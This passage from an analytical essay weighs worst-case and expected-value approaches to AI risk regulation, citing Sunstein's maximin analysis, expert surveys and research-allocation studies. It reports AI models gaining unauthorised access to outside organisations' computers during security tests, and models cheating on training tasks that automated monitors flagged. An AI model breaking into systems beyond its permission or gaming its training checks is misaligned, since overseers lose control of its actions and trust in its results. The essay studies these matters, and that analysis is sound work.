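They would rather spend the effort on resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. For cyberattacks, that means helping hospitals, schools and power grids find and repair flaws. For biological weapons, it means better checks on orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, so they are useful even if the worst-case estimates are wrong.

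Kapoor and Narayanan cited as evidence programs that search software for flaws automatically. Anyone can download these programs, which for years have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders adopted them and usually benefited more than attackers, partly because defenders know their own systems better. But Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites for a period in the internet's early years. A few months' delay could be valuable in such a period, and they accepted that testing before release might give defenders time to prepare.

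The unreliability of the estimates also doesn't show that restrictions would be wasteful. Nobody can say how much expected harm a restriction would prevent without knowing whether the risk is 1 percent or 1 in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom, but that is a principle about liberty and doesn't settle which hazard deserves more effort.

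The argument for treating AI as a normal technology applies mainly to rules that anticipate future harm. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, pointed out that it does not extend to laws on existing harms, such as misinformation and deepfakes. Lawmakers who accepted the argument could consistently regulate those harms more while doing less about hypothetical ones.

### Losses that nobody can undo

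An official who leaves a catastrophe out of a cost-benefit analysis because its probability is unknown is treating that probability as zero. The legal scholar Daniel Farber warned that this can seriously skew the analysis, and gave runaway AI as an example. So ignoring worst cases can misallocate effort, as can exaggerating them.

Some AI decisions are also permanent. In another hypothetical case, a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous. Publication will bring benefits worth 20, but it will also cause harm of 100 if the model is dangerous.

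- Publishing now has an expected value of 20 − (0.1 × 100) = 10.
- A six-month test would show whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefits from 20 to 18. If the developer publishes only when the model is safe, the expected value is 0.9 × 18 = 16.2.

Waiting is better, even though publishing now has a positive expected value. The answer changes if the developer keeps the model on its own computers and can withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. If early withdrawal limits the harm to 10 but leaves no benefit, releasing the model now is worth (0.9 × 20) − (0.1 × 10) = 17, slightly more than waiting.

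Viscusi and Zeckhauser advise trying the less certain treatment and learning from it, which is sound when a bad choice can be reversed. When it can't, the chance to learn is a reason to delay. A precautionary rating can provide time to learn, as it did during the 25 days in which OpenAI investigated whether Astra had reached the Critical level.

Waiting is worth less if the tests are poor. If the six-month test catches only half of dangerous models, the value of waiting falls from 16.2 to 12.1, which is only slightly better than publishing immediately. Anthropic found this weakness in its own audits in 2026, when it investigated incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' computers during security tests. It reported that its audits before release had not led it to expect such severe misbehaviour, and it has since added tests aimed at that behaviour.

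Many organisations may also rely on the same few models, so their losses can be correlated. If 1,000 hospitals each run their own software, with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failure each year, an average of one hospital will fail each year, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all 1,000 use one AI model with the same chance of failure, the average is still one hospital a year, but they all fail together and none can take the others' patients. The expected harm to patients is therefore higher.

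Correlation between failures is a reason for a developer to consider what would happen if everything failed at once, but it doesn't justify exaggerating the chance of that happening. Nichols and Zeckhauser made a similar argument about mass deaths.

### When a worst-case rule makes sense

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discussed what a regulator should do when nobody can supply a usable probability. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, means knowing what could happen without being able to say how likely it is. One response is the maximin rule, under which a regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

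Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, started from three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set for this rule. The probabilities must be unknown or extremely uncertain, the person choosing must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes that a person could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who applied these conditions to environmental policy, added that the threat must be credible.

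The condition about gains is the most problematic for AI. Sunstein wrote that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. His example is a technology whose best outcome is a net benefit of $2 billion a year and whose worst is a net loss of $10 million. A regulator who compared only the worst outcomes would ban it, and Sunstein thought that could be a mistake even if the probabilities were unknown.

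Some decisions don't need exact probabilities. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

Sunstein also described the kind of misallocation that worries critics of upper bounds. He imagined a society that faces 10 or 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and an equal number of lesser harms, some of which have a 90 percent chance of happening. Eliminating any one of these risks is expensive. Under the maximin rule, the society eliminates the catastrophes first, and eliminating even one may leave it with no money to prevent the harms that are almost certain to occur.

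He concluded that the rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, neither option offers far greater gains, and caution does not cause extremely large losses. He thought decision theory offers no simple rule for the hardest cases. But he considered strong protective measures reasonable, even if some later proved unnecessary, when the danger of catastrophe is real, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

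The conversation filters that Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4 fit these conditions fairly well. They block some harmless questions, but people keep most of the model's benefits. A permanent ban on publishing the weights of advanced models would fit less well, because many more people would lose something they value. Sunstein also warned that scholars had once cited genetically modified crops and nuclear power as cases where the maximin rule should apply, and he thought both examples now looked badly out of date.

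His analysis limits what Narayanan and Kapoor can conclude from unreliable probabilities. If they are right that no estimate is credible, officials can't rely on expected values but can still compare the worst outcomes with the cost of preventing them. When prevention is cheap, not knowing the odds is a reason to go ahead with it.

### Safeguards that work against several hazards

The misallocation argument is strongest when each dollar can reduce only one hazard, but much AI safety work can reduce several at once. Stronger security, for example, makes it harder to steal a model for use in biological weapons, cyberattacks or fraud. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap groups its goals under security, safeguards, alignment (making sure that a model does not cause harm on its own and behaves as its developer intends) and policy, not by individual hazard.

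In the three-hazard example, suppose that for the price of removing one hazard, the planner could instead buy a shared safeguard that cuts all three in half. This would prevent 306 units of expected harm, compared with 457 from removing C alone. If neither B's nor C's harm can exceed 1,000, the safeguard would prevent 101 units, almost as much as the 105 from removing A. The planner doesn't know whether this limit exists. Removing C prevents only 53 units if it does, and removing A prevents about 350 fewer units than removing C if it doesn't. The shared safeguard isn't the best choice in either case, but it avoids both of these large mistakes.

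The result depends on the safeguard working against every hazard. A filter for questions about viruses does nothing about biased hiring software, and securing a model's weights against theft doesn't help when the company publishes them.

Hazards can also affect one another. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse. If so, reducing a present harm might also lower the chance of a catastrophe, though the paper proposes mechanisms but doesn't estimate the size of the effect. A blog post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, claims more generally that concern about one AI harm usually supports concern about others.

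### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Critics often make the opposite claim, that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms already happening. An editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes the editorial and disagrees with it.

The claim depends on several causal steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers separately. In one version, warnings about extinction increase hype and investment, which distract people from present harms. The paper suggests that ChatGPT's success explains the investment more simply, and that the investment may have led to the warnings. It also notes that AI companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

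Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make individuals less concerned about present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate should not be a choice between the two.

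This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim. But money an agency spends on one risk can't be spent on another, even though people can worry about one risk without worrying less about another. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar point and says that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

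### What researchers and companies work on

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected papers on generative AI from five companies and six US universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and identified 1,178 that dealt with safety or reliability. Company researchers concentrated increasingly on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers, and 6 percent of the universities', dealt with what Strauss and colleagues considered high-stakes uses and risks of released products, such as medical advice, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

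These percentages are shares of all the papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The companies published 1,527 papers in total. About 16 percent were on safety, and about 67 papers, after adjustment for shared authorship, were on the high-stakes topics. Those topics could therefore make up as much as 27 percent of the safety papers.

The universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies published 8, a ratio of nearly 7 to 1, compared with a little over 2 to 1 for generative AI papers overall. Only 6 company papers dealt with effects on behaviour, and no paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them.

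Strauss and colleagues blamed both commercial incentives and an "ideology" of existential risk, but their data can't separate the two. A company may avoid publishing research on addictive features because the results could help people who are suing it, and that would produce the same gap even if nobody at the company worried about extinction. Work done before release also doesn't necessarily concern catastrophes, since alignment affects how a chatbot answers ordinary questions as well. The count also leaves out unpublished work, including much of what companies do to monitor their products.

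Even a complete count would need a standard to compare it with, and experts don't agree on one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, each of whom chose the three types of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030.

| Risk | Experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 23.5% |
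| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had chosen at random, 12.5 percent of them would have picked each risk, and even the leading risk got only about twice that. The answers also depended on the question. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but 20th for severity. Only experts on each risk rated its severity, while everyone chose their main concerns from the full list.

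Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) disclosed that about 150 product engineers had moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers had also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and the product teams had paused most new features. The announcement came a month after the company revealed its models' break-ins, but the effort had started in early April, as Fortune also reported. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work.

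Anthropic said it made the move because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its own use of AI agents had outgrown its older methods of control, and it was adding new infrastructure quickly. These reasons combine observations with a forecast of what attackers might do, and the company published no estimate of the risk. The engineers came from product development, so the move did not take staff away from work on another hazard. If anything, it shows that a company can enlarge its safety budget when it is worried enough.

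The same post contains better evidence that attention is scarce. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its staff could check them. Automated monitors flagged tasks on which a model could cheat, but people had to decide each case, and they sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April the company stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of them and reinstated those only after repairs.

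A monitor that flags anything suspicious is a kind of conservative assessor. Too many false alarms can use up reviewers' time and make them less likely to believe correct alarms. Nichols and Zeckhauser feared the same disbelief from officials who knew that their risk estimates were inflated. Anthropic did not say how many of the warnings were false, so its account doesn't show that excessive caution was the cause.

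According to Anthropic, the spring security effort also overlooked evaluations, above all those run by outside organisations. The break-ins the company reported in July happened in an outside evaluator's test environment, which someone had left connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic misdirected its effort because it overlooked this hazard, not because it exaggerated another.

None of this research tests whether worst-case estimates moved money or staff from a larger AI hazard to a smaller one, and no other published study seems to either. A test like the one Viscusi and Hamilton ran on Superfund would require a developer's spending on each hazard, its worst-case and expected risk estimates, and the amount of harm the spending prevented. Superfund's records contained the costs and the estimates. AI developers publish ratings without probabilities, and the cost of a safeguard that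 covers several hazards is hard to divide among them.
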